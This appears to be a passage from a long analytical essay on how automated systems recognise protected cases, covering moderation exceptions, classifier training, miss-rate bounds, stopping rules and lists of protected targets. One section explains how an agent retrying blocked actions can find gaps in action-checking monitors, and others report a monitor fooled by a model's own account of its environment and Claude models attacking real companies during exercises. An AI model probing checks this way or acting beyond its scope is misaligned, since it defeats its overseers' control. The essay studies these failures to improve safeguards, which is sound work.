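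In November 2025, an Indian news organisation posted a video in which a woman on a bus films a man trying to grope her and confronts him. The caption praised her and raised the issue of women's safety. Meta allows footage of non-consensual touching if it raises awareness without "entertainment or sensational context", the victim is not identifiable and there is no nudity. The post met all three conditions, but human reviewers missed the exception in all three of their reviews, and Meta's policy specialists missed it too.

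The other video, from Brazil, shows a man on a bus holding his genitals through his clothes. Human reviewers removed it as a "creepshot", a secretly taken sexual image, and rejected the appeal. Meta later decided the rule didn't apply, since the poster had not tried to mock, sexualise or identify the man. The Oversight Board agreed, but also wrote that Meta's internal guidance had required reviewers to remove the video. That is hard to follow, because the Board also says the guidance required removal only if a post did one of those three things. The man's side profile was visible, so the reviewers may have thought the video identified him.

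| Post | Who or what removed it | Who or what rejected the appeal | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-cancer symptoms, 2020 | A nudity classifier | Facebook, possibly without human review | The software did not recognise the Portuguese words |
| Colombian cartoon, 2022 | A match with a banked image | Meta, under a different rule | A reviewer had banked a permitted image |
| Al-Shifa video, 2023 | Automated systems | Automated systems | Neither decision took account of the purpose |
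| Indian bus video, 2025 | Human reviewers and policy specialists | A human reviewer | People failed to apply an exception with an undefined term |

Automation made some of these errors faster and more numerous, but people can make the same kind of error without it. In the Indian case, reviewers could see what the video showed and understand its caption. But Meta had never defined "sensational context", even internally, and only specialists could grant the exception, so ordinary reviewers had to recognise a possible case and pass it on. A classifier trained on these reviewers' decisions would probably learn to remove such videos too.

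Two cases are too few to show whether people or software miss exceptions more often. In the Colombian case, human reviewers caused the original mistake and then correctly decided nearly all the appeals. Adding a reviewer seems to help when the rule is clear and the software has overlooked something that a person would notice, as with the breast-cancer post. It seems to help less when the reviewers don't know what the exception means.

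### What an appeal can undo

As with permission in the hacking incidents, examining the item alone can't show whether an exception applies, because that depends on purpose and context.

Unlike someone asleep in a bin, the person behind a post can supply evidence of its purpose, and may lie. The Oversight Board worries about people who present shocking videos as awareness-raising to earn money from the attention they attract. The Brazilian user was a self-described journalist whose profile also invited advertisers, and either fact could influence a reviewer's judgment. If a platform exempted every picture with the words "breast cancer" on it, pornographers would soon add those words to their pictures.

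Moderators can also choose something milder than removal, whereas a saw can only cut or not cut. A warning screen or an age limit keeps a questionable post available while protecting people who don't want to see it. But when Meta puts a warning screen on a sensitive post, it also stops recommending the post to other users. The Board wants Meta to separate the two measures.

The biggest difference is that a platform can usually put a post back. Since the EU's Digital Services Act gave users a right to challenge moderation decisions, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) dates this tally to February 2026. People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, so the rate for all decisions is probably much lower. Users can also go to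 outside bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe, which received more than 24,000 complaints in the year to March 2026, according to Courthouse News.

Meta can operate with roughly one in ten of its removals being wrongful because users can appeal, though nobody would accept that error rate from a machine that might crush people. An appeal helps only if the user makes one and somebody judges it properly, and it can still come too late, as it did for the October cancer campaign.

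Restoring a post also requires a surviving copy. In 2023 Meta told the Oversight Board that it kept rule-breaking content for one year. The Board wanted it to identify evidence of possible war crimes and keep that for longer, and Meta replied that it was finalising an approach. Human Rights Watch's *Social Media Platforms Remove War Crimes Evidence* (2020) had called for an independent archive instead. If a platform keeps everything for a year, nobody has to recognise the evidence during that time, but afterwards somebody must decide what to save, and an exempt video can be missed again. Imad needed his footage years after the bombing. By then, according to the BBC, air raids had destroyed the Syrian journalists' original recordings, but Mnemonic, a human-rights organisation in Berlin, had saved three videos of the attack before the platforms removed them.

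## Whether a learned classifier can carry an exception

The classifier that removed the breast-cancer post enforced a rule well and its exception badly. A sceptic could argue that any classifier that learns from examples is likely to go the same way, for four reasons:

1. Protected cases are rare, so the training data contains few of them or none.
2. Training minimises average error, which barely changes if the classifier gets every protected case wrong.
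3. The fact that makes a case protected may be missing from the classifier's input.
4. A system that searches for ways to finish its task may find the cases its classifier gets wrong.

Any one of these could cause misses by itself, so refuting the other three would not make a classifier safe.

### Learning an exception from a few examples

If one item in 100,000 is protected, a training set of 100,000 random items has a 37% chance of containing no protected items and a 37% chance of containing exactly one. Classifiers rarely learn to recognize something that is missing from their training data. For instance, the safety-trained VLA in the household experiments had no examples of declining in its training, and it never declined a task.

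Even data that includes examples of an exception may not fully determine it. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) reports an experiment in which two language models edited a network's weights to give it one party's private exceptions to a shared rule. Both left out the same condition. Their edits fitted every record the party had supplied, so checking against those records could not have revealed the mistake, but they produced 1,575 errors across all possible inputs.

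Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, analyzed how a learning algorithm should treat a single example of something unusual. He models a class such as "bird" as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different species seen from different angles. A few are common and many are rare, but the algorithm isn't given this information in advance. In a training set of *n* examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. If one of these makes up about 1/*n* of all cases, learning the label of its only example will probably improve predictions for the whole subpopulation. If it is far rarer, learning the label is almost useless. One example isn't enough to distinguish these situations, so the algorithm has to learn both labels to get close to the lowest possible error.

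Feldman calls this *memorisation* and measures it by comparing training with and without the example:

memorisation of example *i* = P(correct on *i* after training with it) − P(correct on *i* after training without it)

A value near 1 means that the algorithm gets the example right only because the example was in its training data. In one of his calculations, there are 50,000 subpopulations, where the second is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common as the first, and so on. In a training set of 50,000 examples, about 17% are then the only one from their subpopulation, and an algorithm that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable. Techniques that limit memorisation, such as compressing a model, tend to reduce accuracy most on rare groups. If a company shrinks a person detector to fit on a robot, the detector could therefore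 start to fail on unusual cases first.

Feldman's result partly answers the first premise, because it means one example can be enough to cover others like it. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised examples can also help with new combinations. A detector that had seen one cat in a sack and one child in a box might then recognise a child in a sack. But the theory assumes that learning one example carries over to the rest of its subpopulation. It is also unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025).

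Engineers can stage rare cases instead of waiting for them to turn up, or they can describe the exception in words to a model that can already interpret them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the second approach to developers who have too few samples to train a good classifier for each risk.

### What an average hides

The second premise holds even when the training data contains many protected cases, as long as ordinary ones vastly outnumber them. For example, a hypothetical training set of a million items might include 100 protected ones.

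| Classifier | Protected items missed | Ordinary items flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 100 | 0 | 99.99% |
| Flags 90 protected items and 200 ordinary ones | 10 | 200 | 99.98% |

Training for accuracy would favour the first classifier.

Measuring recall exposes this failure, but recall is also an average. If a test contains 980 people standing and 20 lying down, a detector that finds everyone standing and nobody lying down has a recall of 98%. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) named this problem *hidden stratification*. It occurs when a class contains unlabelled subsets and the model does much worse on some of them.

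Their clearest example is a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its errors found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. It seems to have learned partly to recognise the treatment. Since 80% of the positive test images showed a drain, the overall score was a poor measure of how well the model worked for untreated patients, whose lives are most at risk.

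The same problem can affect a model that looks almost perfect. A hip-fracture detector with an AUROC of 0.994 found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to find hidden subsets. Experts can list and label the subsets in advance, but will miss any they don't think of. Experts can also look for patterns in the model's errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a rare one. Or software can group similar images and compare error rates. For the collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error group showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. For a set of bone X-rays, the software barely separated the known subsets. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points to a likely reason for such failures. The software groups images by the network's internal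 features, and training makes these insensitive to variation that is irrelevant to the label, so a subset defined by such variation may not show up in them.

### Weighting, a separate detector, and a cap on misses

The simplest remedy for the second premise is *reweighting*, which makes an error on a protected item count for more during training. In the million-item example, counting each miss as three false alarms would be enough to make the second classifier the better one. But somebody has to choose the weight, and the review *Imbalanced classification* (2020) notes that weighting gives no explicit guarantee about the resulting miss rate. Other methods give extra weight to whichever group the model handles worst. These typically require at least approximate knowledge of the groups, according to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), so they are of limited help with subsets that nobody has noticed.

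Engineers can also build a *separate detector* that only looks for protected entities and must be able to stop the action when it finds one. This detector doesn't have to trade accuracy on protected entities against accuracy on the main task, and its designers can adjust its threshold without changing the rest of the system.

*Neyman–Pearson classification* deals with the miss rate directly. The designer chooses the highest acceptable miss rate, α, and then looks for the classifier with the fewest false alarms:

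minimise P(flagged | ordinary), subject to P(not flagged | protected) ≤ α

*Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) illustrates the difference with a score that follows a bell curve for each class. The two curves have the same width and are two standard deviations apart. The classifier flags everything below a threshold. The table adds a case with a much larger number of ordinary items, along with the false-alarm rates, calculated from the same curves.

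| How the designer sets the threshold | Protected items missed | Ordinary items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy, with 2 ordinary items per protected one | 25.7% | 9% |
| For accuracy, with 10,000 ordinary items per protected one | 99.98% | Almost none |
| To cap misses at 5%, whatever the proportions | 5% | 36% |

With 10,000 ordinary items per protected one, the most accurate threshold is right 99.99% of the time and misses practically every protected item. The cap on misses prevents this, but the detector still isn't useful, because its score separates the classes so poorly that meeting the cap means flagging over a third of ordinary items.

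In practice nobody knows the exact curves, so a threshold that looks right on a sample may not be. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) introduced a procedure, the *umbrella algorithm*, that allows for this and works with any classifier that produces a score:

1. Engineers train the classifier but keep back *n* protected examples.
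2. They score these examples and sort them from the most obviously protected to the most ordinary-looking.
3. They place the threshold at the *k*th example, so that the system flags anything that looks no more ordinary than that one.
4. They choose the smallest *k* for which the chance that the true miss rate exceeds α is at most δ, a tolerance they have picked in advance.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, give the formula for an upper bound on that chance:

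*v*(*k*) = sum from *j* = *k* to *n* of C(*n*, *j*) × (1 − α)^*j* × α^(*n* − *j*)

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* items from *n*. With 1,000 examples, a cap of 1% and a tolerance of 5%, the formula gives *k* = 996, so the threshold may miss only four of the examples. A designer who instead allowed ten misses, exactly 1% of the sample, could face a chance of about 58% that the true miss rate was above 1%.

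The strictest threshold flags every object except those that look more ordinary than all the protected examples. For this threshold the formula reduces to (1 − α)^*n*. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) explains that if this value is larger than δ, no other threshold can meet the tolerance. With a 5% cap and a 5% tolerance, the engineers therefore need at least 59 protected examples.

*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) finds that wrong labels can make the plain method far too cautious, presumably because ordinary items mislabeled as protected raise the threshold. The guarantee also covers only future cases that resemble the examples, and it holds only on average. A detector could meet a 5% cap and still miss everyone who is lying down, if they make up less than 5% of the people it encounters.

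### Identical inputs that need different answers

None of these remedies helps if the classifier's input doesn't contain the deciding fact. If a protected object and an unprotected one produce identical inputs, a classifier that gives the same answer to the same input will be wrong about one of them, however much data it has learned from. The example pairs are invented.

| The input | When it is ordinary | When it is protected | What would separate them |
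|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph of a closed box | The box contains shoes | The box contains a child | The box's weight, or a thermal image |
| A command to overwrite the code at an address called "origin" | The address is the agent's own test copy | The address is another team's live project | A list of which addresses belong to whom |
| A message that calls somebody by a slur | A stranger sends it as an insult | A member of the insulted group sends it to a friend | Who the sender and recipient are |

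The breast-cancer post was a different kind of failure, because the deciding words were in the picture.

Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, deliberately included undecidable cases in a test of systems that check an AI agent's actions before they happen. For instance, whether the agent was pushing code outside the project could depend on whether "origin" was the project's own repository, which the command doesn't reveal. Sometimes the system receives the deciding fact but discards it. When Beno cut off long actions after 16 kilobytes, as a system might to save money, recall fell by 9 to 39 points for 19 of 21 models. Only 20 actions were long enough for this test, but ten models' recall fell from 100% to exactly 65.2%, which suggests that the missing text caused the drop and that a better model would not have helped.

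A classifier can also lack the current rule. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested moderation of hostility between men and women on 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, where they work. When a policy change added exemptions, the labels of 20% of the posts changed, and a fine-tuned model's average precision and recall fell from about 77% to 65%. Their own system, which takes a vote among the labels of the most similar past cases, stayed at about 83% after they updated the labels of the affected cases. They probably didn't retrain the fine-tuned model on the new labels. If so, its drop shows how quickly a learned exception goes out of date, not that a model can't learn one.

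The best reply to the third premise is that somebody can often supply the missing fact. A depot can install a scale, and a company can list its live servers. This is harder when the missing fact is a person's purpose, because the system may have only that person's word for it.

### From keywords to written policies

Early hate-speech classifiers learned a rule from labelled examples but picked up little of its exceptions. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 3,728 short test posts, including harmless ones that closely resemble hateful ones. They tested two commercial products and two versions of BERT, a language model of the time, which they had trained on different sets of tweets. The table shows the percentage of posts that each classified correctly.

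| Type of post | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| Harmless: quotes hate speech to condemn it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Harmless: uses a reclaimed slur | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Harmless: negates a hateful statement | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |

SiftNinja did well on two of the harmless types mainly because it flagged so little. The other three models flagged hateful words mostly regardless of the context that made them harmless. Hidden stratification appeared here too, as the first BERT model's score of 39.5% on reclaimed slurs combined 100% on one slur with 0% on three others.

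These models are long obsolete, but *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) found similar trouble in language models from around 2024. It compared eight models' judgments with those of community members on 300 posts containing slurs. Agreement was close to what random guessing would produce, and one model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use. Adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. But the community members judged each post assuming its author belonged to the group. If the models weren't told to assume this, some of the disagreement comes from missing information rather than poor reading.

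Newer moderation models read a written policy and reason about how it applies. OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, in October 2025. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test that gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. The larger model scored 46.3%, against 43.2% for the much bigger gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, but a rare exception is unlikely to provide that many examples.

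*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested exceptions more directly. Models read a policy and a conversation between a user and a chatbot, and had to list every rule the chatbot had broken. The simplest policies had independent rules. Harder ones added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expressed a similar structure in invented terminology. Some models also judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already gathered for them. The figures are percentages of conversations in which the whole list was right.

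| Model | How it read the policy | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | In invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | All at once | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

Longer policies, rather than trouble with exceptions, could account for GPT-5.5's whole drop from 54.0% to 35.3%. The policies grew from about 16 rules to 29, and if the model's errors were independent, both scores would correspond to judging about 96% of individual rules correctly. By the same calculation, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's accuracy on individual rules fell from 94% to 87%, which length alone doesn't explain. That model recovered when it judged one rule at a time, so a designer who uses a small model should probably give it one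 exception at a time.

Zhang and colleagues found that exceptions became the main source of error for most models. Models often applied an exception because of one suggestive phrase and overlooked context that ruled it out. In moderation, this error would leave forbidden posts up rather than remove protected ones. *ContextAdapt* (2026) found the opposite error more common, though both were rare. Models failed to apply a documented professional exception in 3.5% of the relevant responses and wrongly applied one in 1.3%.

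Exceptions to exceptions are harder to get right. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) gave models rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right in one set, and in all seven errors it failed to recognise someone or something as eligible. When prompted to check each exemption separately, it made only four errors of this kind but 20 in the opposite direction. The company behind the study sells a system that executes such rules as formal logic, which gives it a reason to look for failures in language models. Formal logic is still a sensible approach where the rule is precise and the facts are known, but it can't establish the facts themselves, such as whether there is a child in the box.

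Beno's results are the most encouraging, though he too works for a company with a product in this area. He tested *decision models*, which answer yes-or-no questions with probabilities and generate no text, on made-up actions by coding agents. Each model checked every action against rules such as "permanently deletes data". With a one-sentence definition of each rule, the model Jev 1.14 had a recall of 89.3% and interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. Adding examples and counterexamples raised its recall to 98.2% and cut the share of harmless actions it interrupted to 4.8%. Recall rose for all 23 models in this comparison, without retraining. The strongest models did equally well when Beno replaced the names of specific commands with general descriptions, so they weren't just matching words. This is good evidence against the first premise, at least for exceptions that people can put into words.

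### When the system searches for a way through

A test like Beno's measures how often a classifier fails on cases that somebody else chose, but an agent trying to finish a task chooses which cases the classifier sees. If a check blocks it from deleting a folder, it may try moving the folder, overwriting the files or running a script that deletes them. It can do this without intending to evade the check, because capable agents try another approach when something fails.

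The seven best models in Beno's test missed between 0.5% and 1.3% of hazardous actions entirely. Suppose a check misses 1% of hazardous actions, and an agent tries different versions of the same action until one gets through. If the errors were independent, the agent would have a 10% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts and a 63% chance within 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real errors are probably correlated, since a check that recognises one way of deleting a folder is likely to recognise another. That makes the agent less likely to succeed by chance, but once it finds a gap, the same method may keep working.

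Some evidence suggests that such gaps exist. Beno cites the JevOut study, in which deliberately chosen but ordinary-looking background details turned a decision model's correct answers into errors. Anthropic's monitor failed in a related way when it treated Mythos 5's environment as simulated because the model had described it that way, though nothing suggests that the model wrote the description to deceive the monitor. Neither case shows an agent finding a classifier's errors by trial and error in normal work, so the fourth premise is plausible but has less direct support than the others.

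Designers can make such a search harder. If the check receives only the action, and not the agent's explanation, the agent can't use an explanation to get past it. The check can also treat repeated attempts at a blocked action as one attempt and stop the agent after the first few, much like Meta's circuit breaker for image banks. If developers don't reward an agent in training for getting past the check, the agent is less likely to learn how.

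### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a detector has a true miss rate of *p*. Its chance of getting through *n* independent trials with protected items without a miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The strictest threshold in the umbrella algorithm uses the same calculation, with α in place of *p* and δ in place of 0.05.

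| Trials without a miss | Highest miss rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 300 | About 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

The robot arm that recognised all 30 contacts with a dummy arm could therefore still miss nearly one contact in ten. If a single miss occurred during testing, showing a miss rate of no more than 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000.

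Only trials with protected items count toward the bound. If one item in 100,000 is protected, a depot would have to process about 3 billion items to encounter 30,000 protected ones. In practice, testers have to stage most of their cases, and the bound then applies only to cases like the staged ones.

The trials must also be independent. Simpson and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 ten times on each of the seven cases it had got wrong, and it failed all 70 times. They calculated an upper bound of 4.19% on its chance of success, close to 3/70. This is good evidence that the model failed consistently on those seven cases, but little evidence of how it would do on an eighth. Likewise, 30,000 photographs of the same 30 people in boxes would be closer to 30 independent trials than to 30,000. Beno allowed for this by treating all test actions from the same scenario as one unit when he calculated his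 margins of error.

Finally, the bound applies only to the tested version. In Simpson and colleagues' insurance cases, GPT-5.4's score rose from 96.6% to 100% between March and April 2026, under the same name and with no announced change. That was an improvement, but a silent update could also introduce a miss that 30,000 earlier trials had ruled out.

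## What to do when the identity is in doubt

No detector is perfect, so a system will often have to decide what to do while unsure what an item is. It can act, stop, or look for more evidence first. The best choice depends on how likely the item is to be protected and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### The stopping rule

Let *p* be the chance that the item is a protected entity, *H* the harm of a miss, and *D* the cost of a needless stop in the same units. A system that acts does harm only if the item is protected, so its expected cost is *p* × *H*. A system that stops loses something only if the item is ordinary, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *D*. Acting is therefore better only when

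*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *D*, which is the same as *p* < *D* ÷ (*D* + *H*)

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold for stopping is 1 in 10,001, so an alarm with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being genuine justifies stopping. Out of 1,000 such stops, 999 would be needless and do 999*D* of harm in total, but the other would prevent a harm of 10,000*D*.

The table applies the rule to the detector described earlier, for a depot where one item in 100,000 is protected.

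| How bad a miss is | Stop if the chance is above | Flagged item (1 in 1,000) | Item nobody has examined (1 in 100,000) | Item the detector did not flag (1 in 10 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × *D* | 1 in 101 | Act | Act | Act |
| 10,000 × *D* | 1 in 10,001 | Stop | Act | Act |
| 1,000,000 × *D* | 1 in 1,000,001 | Stop | Stop | Act |

In the last row, the depot couldn't operate without a detector, because it would have to stop for every item. With one, it can handle everything the detector doesn't flag.

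A designer who sets any threshold above zero is implicitly weighing a life against a delay, even though some people will object to that comparison. Letting a machine act when there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the object is protected means treating a miss as less than 999 times as bad as a needless stop.

Stopping can also be dangerous, for example if a robot is carrying a patient or a car is on a motorway, and *D* has to include that danger.

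The estimate of *p* may be a bigger problem, because it often comes from the same system that is trying to finish the task. Claude Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered this to 1 or 2% when researchers questioned it. Even the lower estimate was a reason to stop if breaking into a real company is at least 100 times as bad as giving up on an exercise.

### When to check first

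Suppose an item has probability *p* of being protected, acting on a protected item does harm *H*, and stopping needlessly causes a loss *D*. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *H* from acting and (1 − *p*) × *D* from stopping. A perfect check is worth making if the loss from making it, *C*, is less than both. If *H* is 10,000 times *D* and an item has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being protected, the expected loss from acting is 0.1*D*, so the check is worthwhile if *C* is less than that. For a flagged item, it is worthwhile for almost any *C* below *D*.

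Real checks are sometimes wrong. The next table compares the options for an item with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being protected, when a check costs 0.05*D* and the imperfect checks flag 2% of ordinary items.

| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act without checking | 10*D* |
| Stop without checking | 1.00*D* |
| Make a perfect check | 0.05*D* |
| Make a check that misses 5% of protected entities | 0.57*D* |
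| Make a check that misses 10% of protected entities | 1.07*D* |

The last check is worse than simply stopping, because the system should stop whatever the result. Even if an item passes, the chance that it is protected is about 1 in 9,800, which is just above the threshold.

A check is also of little use if it repeats the original mistake, as when Anthropic's monitor relied on the model's own account of its environment. Some checks can themselves cause harm. For example, an agent that probes a live server to find out whether it is real may crash it.

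Another option is to make the action reversible, which lowers *H*. An agent that moves old files to a quarantine folder instead of deleting them can restore any that turn out to matter. If this cuts the harm of a mistake from 10,000*D* to 10*D*, the agent can go ahead whenever the chance that a file is protected is below 1 in 11.

### One-sided tests and nonperson predicates

As *H* grows, the threshold approaches zero, and eventually the system may act only on items that are certainly not protected. The system then needs a one-sided test, which returns either "definitely not protected" or "don't know". It may return "don't know" for any number of ordinary items, but it must never clear a protected entity. For example, a parcel that weighs 300 grams can't contain a living person, so weighing it is enough to clear it. It could contain a hamster, so the same test would not be safe if animals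 were protected too.

In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed such a test for AI systems that predict human behaviour. He worried that the most accurate model of a person might be a simulation detailed enough to be a person itself, and that an AI might create and delete trillions of these while testing hypotheses. Arbital uses Nick Bostrom's term *mindcrime* for moral harm that an AI does through its own thinking. Here the task object is a program that the AI may run and discard, and the protected entity is a person inside it.

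A *nonperson predicate* is a function that returns 1 for every person and either 0 or 1 for anything else, so a result of 0 proves that a program is not a person and a result of 1 leaves the question open. Designers would need only enough understanding of consciousness to identify some programs that lack it, not a full theory. They could use several predicates and run any program for which at least one returned 0. Yudkowsky hoped that quick predicates would clear the vast majority of models, but said he had no nontrivial predicate to offer.

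Using several tests this way is safe only if none of them ever clears a person. If five tests each wrongly clear one person in 1,000, and one clearance is enough for the system to act, together they could wrongly clear up to five in 1,000.

An objection from computer science is that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether running it would create a person. Suppose that a simulation can be a person and that such a procedure exists. We could take any calculation that doesn't involve a person and write a program that performs it and then, if it finishes, simulates a person. Applying the procedure to this program would show whether the calculation finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this.

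The proof doesn't rule out one-sided tests, because they can return "unknown" in the hard cases. Many compilers already use tests like this. They accept only programs that follow rules known to prevent certain errors, so they reject some that would have run correctly.

A test that clears whole classes of programs could still miss a program that runs a person. Arbital's example is a seemingly harmless simulation of gravity, in which an enormous system of orbiting bodies could in principle work as a computer that runs a person. A safe test would therefore have to take into account the particular program and its size, not just its type.

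A test might also be safe but clear too few objects to be useful. *Nonperson predicate*, a later wiki entry by Yudkowsky, gives the extreme example "Rocks are okay, everything else might be a person". This objection is strong for his original problem, because an AI that predicts people needs programs that resemble them. Arbital adds that if designers block the direct ways to model a person, the next best model is unusually likely to be conscious.

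It is much weaker for everyday task objects. For example, a software agent could delete only files that a reliable log shows it created during the current session, and ask about the rest. This simple rule would probably cover much of its routine cleanup.

One objection is that the test itself might create a person. Bogdan Butnaru, commenting on Arbital's page, pointed out that a test that runs a program to determine whether it is conscious has already done the harm by the time it returns "don't know". Even without running the program, a complicated analysis might create a person as a by-product. Nor can anyone use the test to check its own safety, since they would have to run it first.

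Designers could use only very simple tests that inspect a program's code without running it. But simpler tests will usually clear fewer programs, which strengthens the objection that they clear too little. According to Arbital, asking an advanced AI to solve the problem doesn't avoid it, because the AI might create people while working out what a person is. One of Arbital's fallback ideas is to store any simulated people instead of deleting them, much like quarantining files.

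### The rule of doubt in the laws of war

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, has two rules for attackers who are unsure whether a target is civilian. Under Article 50(1), they must treat anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian. Article 52(3) covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as places of worship, houses and schools. If attackers doubt whether such an object is making an effective contribution to military action, they must presume that it is not.

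Article 52(3) applies only to doubt about how an object is being used, and only if the object normally has a civilian purpose. Read literally, it doesn't cover an attacker who is unsure whether a building is a school or a barracks. Article 57 partly fills this gap by requiring attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian. Dinstein, a scholar of the law of war, notes that an enemy can put almost any civilian object to military use, even a hospital or a church, and that the object then becomes a lawful target under certain conditions.

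States disagree about how much doubt is enough to presume that a person is a civilian. Lieber Institute's *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (2025) describes several positions on Article 50(1). When it ratified the treaty, one state declared that the rule applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment of the available facts. Under another state's manual, a person is protected until the state's forces are sure that he or she is not a civilian, but the manual also cites a court judgment that used a standard of reasonableness. A third state would weigh any remaining doubt against the consequences of not attacking.

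The third position is close to the stopping rule, with *D* standing for the consequences of not attacking. In war these can include the deaths of one's own soldiers, so doubt that should stop a warehouse robot may not be enough to stop a soldier. Unlike a nonperson predicate, the law also doesn't require certainty. The Lieber Institute article reports general agreement that an attacker does not need "absolute conviction" that a person is a lawful target.

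Another dispute is whether the rule covers doubt about what someone is doing, as well as who they are. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in fighting. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt has argued that an attacker should be able to presume a civilian is taking part if the civilian voluntarily created the doubt. Nils Melzer, defending the Red Cross's more protective view, replies that doubt often arises from where people happen to be, such as near a checkpoint. The article broadly favors the protective view, but warns that a defending army that exploits the rule can't expect its enemy to keep applying it.

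The United States has not joined the treaty. An earlier edition of its military legal manual denied that customary international law imposed a presumption of civilian status, but the current edition tells commanders to start from one.

### Marking instead of recognising

A system doesn't always have to recognise a protected entity, because somebody can mark it or put it on a list. A *scope list* names what the system may act on, such as the machines in a hacking exercise, and a *no-strike list* names what it must leave alone, such as hospitals and embassies. If a scope list is missing an entry, the system leaves alone something it was allowed to act on, but if a no-strike list is missing one, the system may act on something protected.

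| | An entry is missing | An entry is out of date |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope list** | The system leaves an ordinary task object alone | The system may act on something that has since become protected |
| **No-strike list** | The system may act on a protected entity | The system spares something that no longer needs protection |

A scope list is usually safer because nobody has to think of every protected entity in advance. The list still has to stay in view, because the scope reminders in Anthropic's replays lost much of their effect within a few turns.

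The red cross emblem works like a no-strike list. It identifies medical services, but a military hospital without the emblem is still legally protected, so an attacker can't treat the emblem's absence as permission to attack.

A list also has to reach the people who need it. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the US no-strike list. The US military's investigation found that the crew had left in a hurry without the list. Shortly before the attack, their headquarters received coordinates that matched the hospital's but did not connect them with its entry on the list.

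The International Committee of the Red Cross is developing a digital emblem, because a cross painted on a hospital's roof doesn't protect its computers. In one proposed design, called ADEM, a protected system sends out a cryptographically signed statement of its status, which governments and other authorities can endorse. Attackers would have good reason not to check the statement if doing so revealed that they were planning an attack, so ADEM is designed to let them check it without revealing this.

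The digital emblem is meant for medical and humanitarian services in armed conflict, so it wouldn't have covered the companies that Claude models attacked. But a similar notice might have helped them, since in Anthropic's replays Claude Opus 4.7 was much more likely to leave a company's system alone if the system carried a notice forbidding access.

### An outdated record: the Minab school

A military target list is a scope list, so an outdated entry can be deadly. On 28 February 2026, a US strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, on land that had once been part of a military compound. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that walls and separate entrances had since divided the school from the base, but US databases still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including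 123 children, while some other reports put the total at 175.

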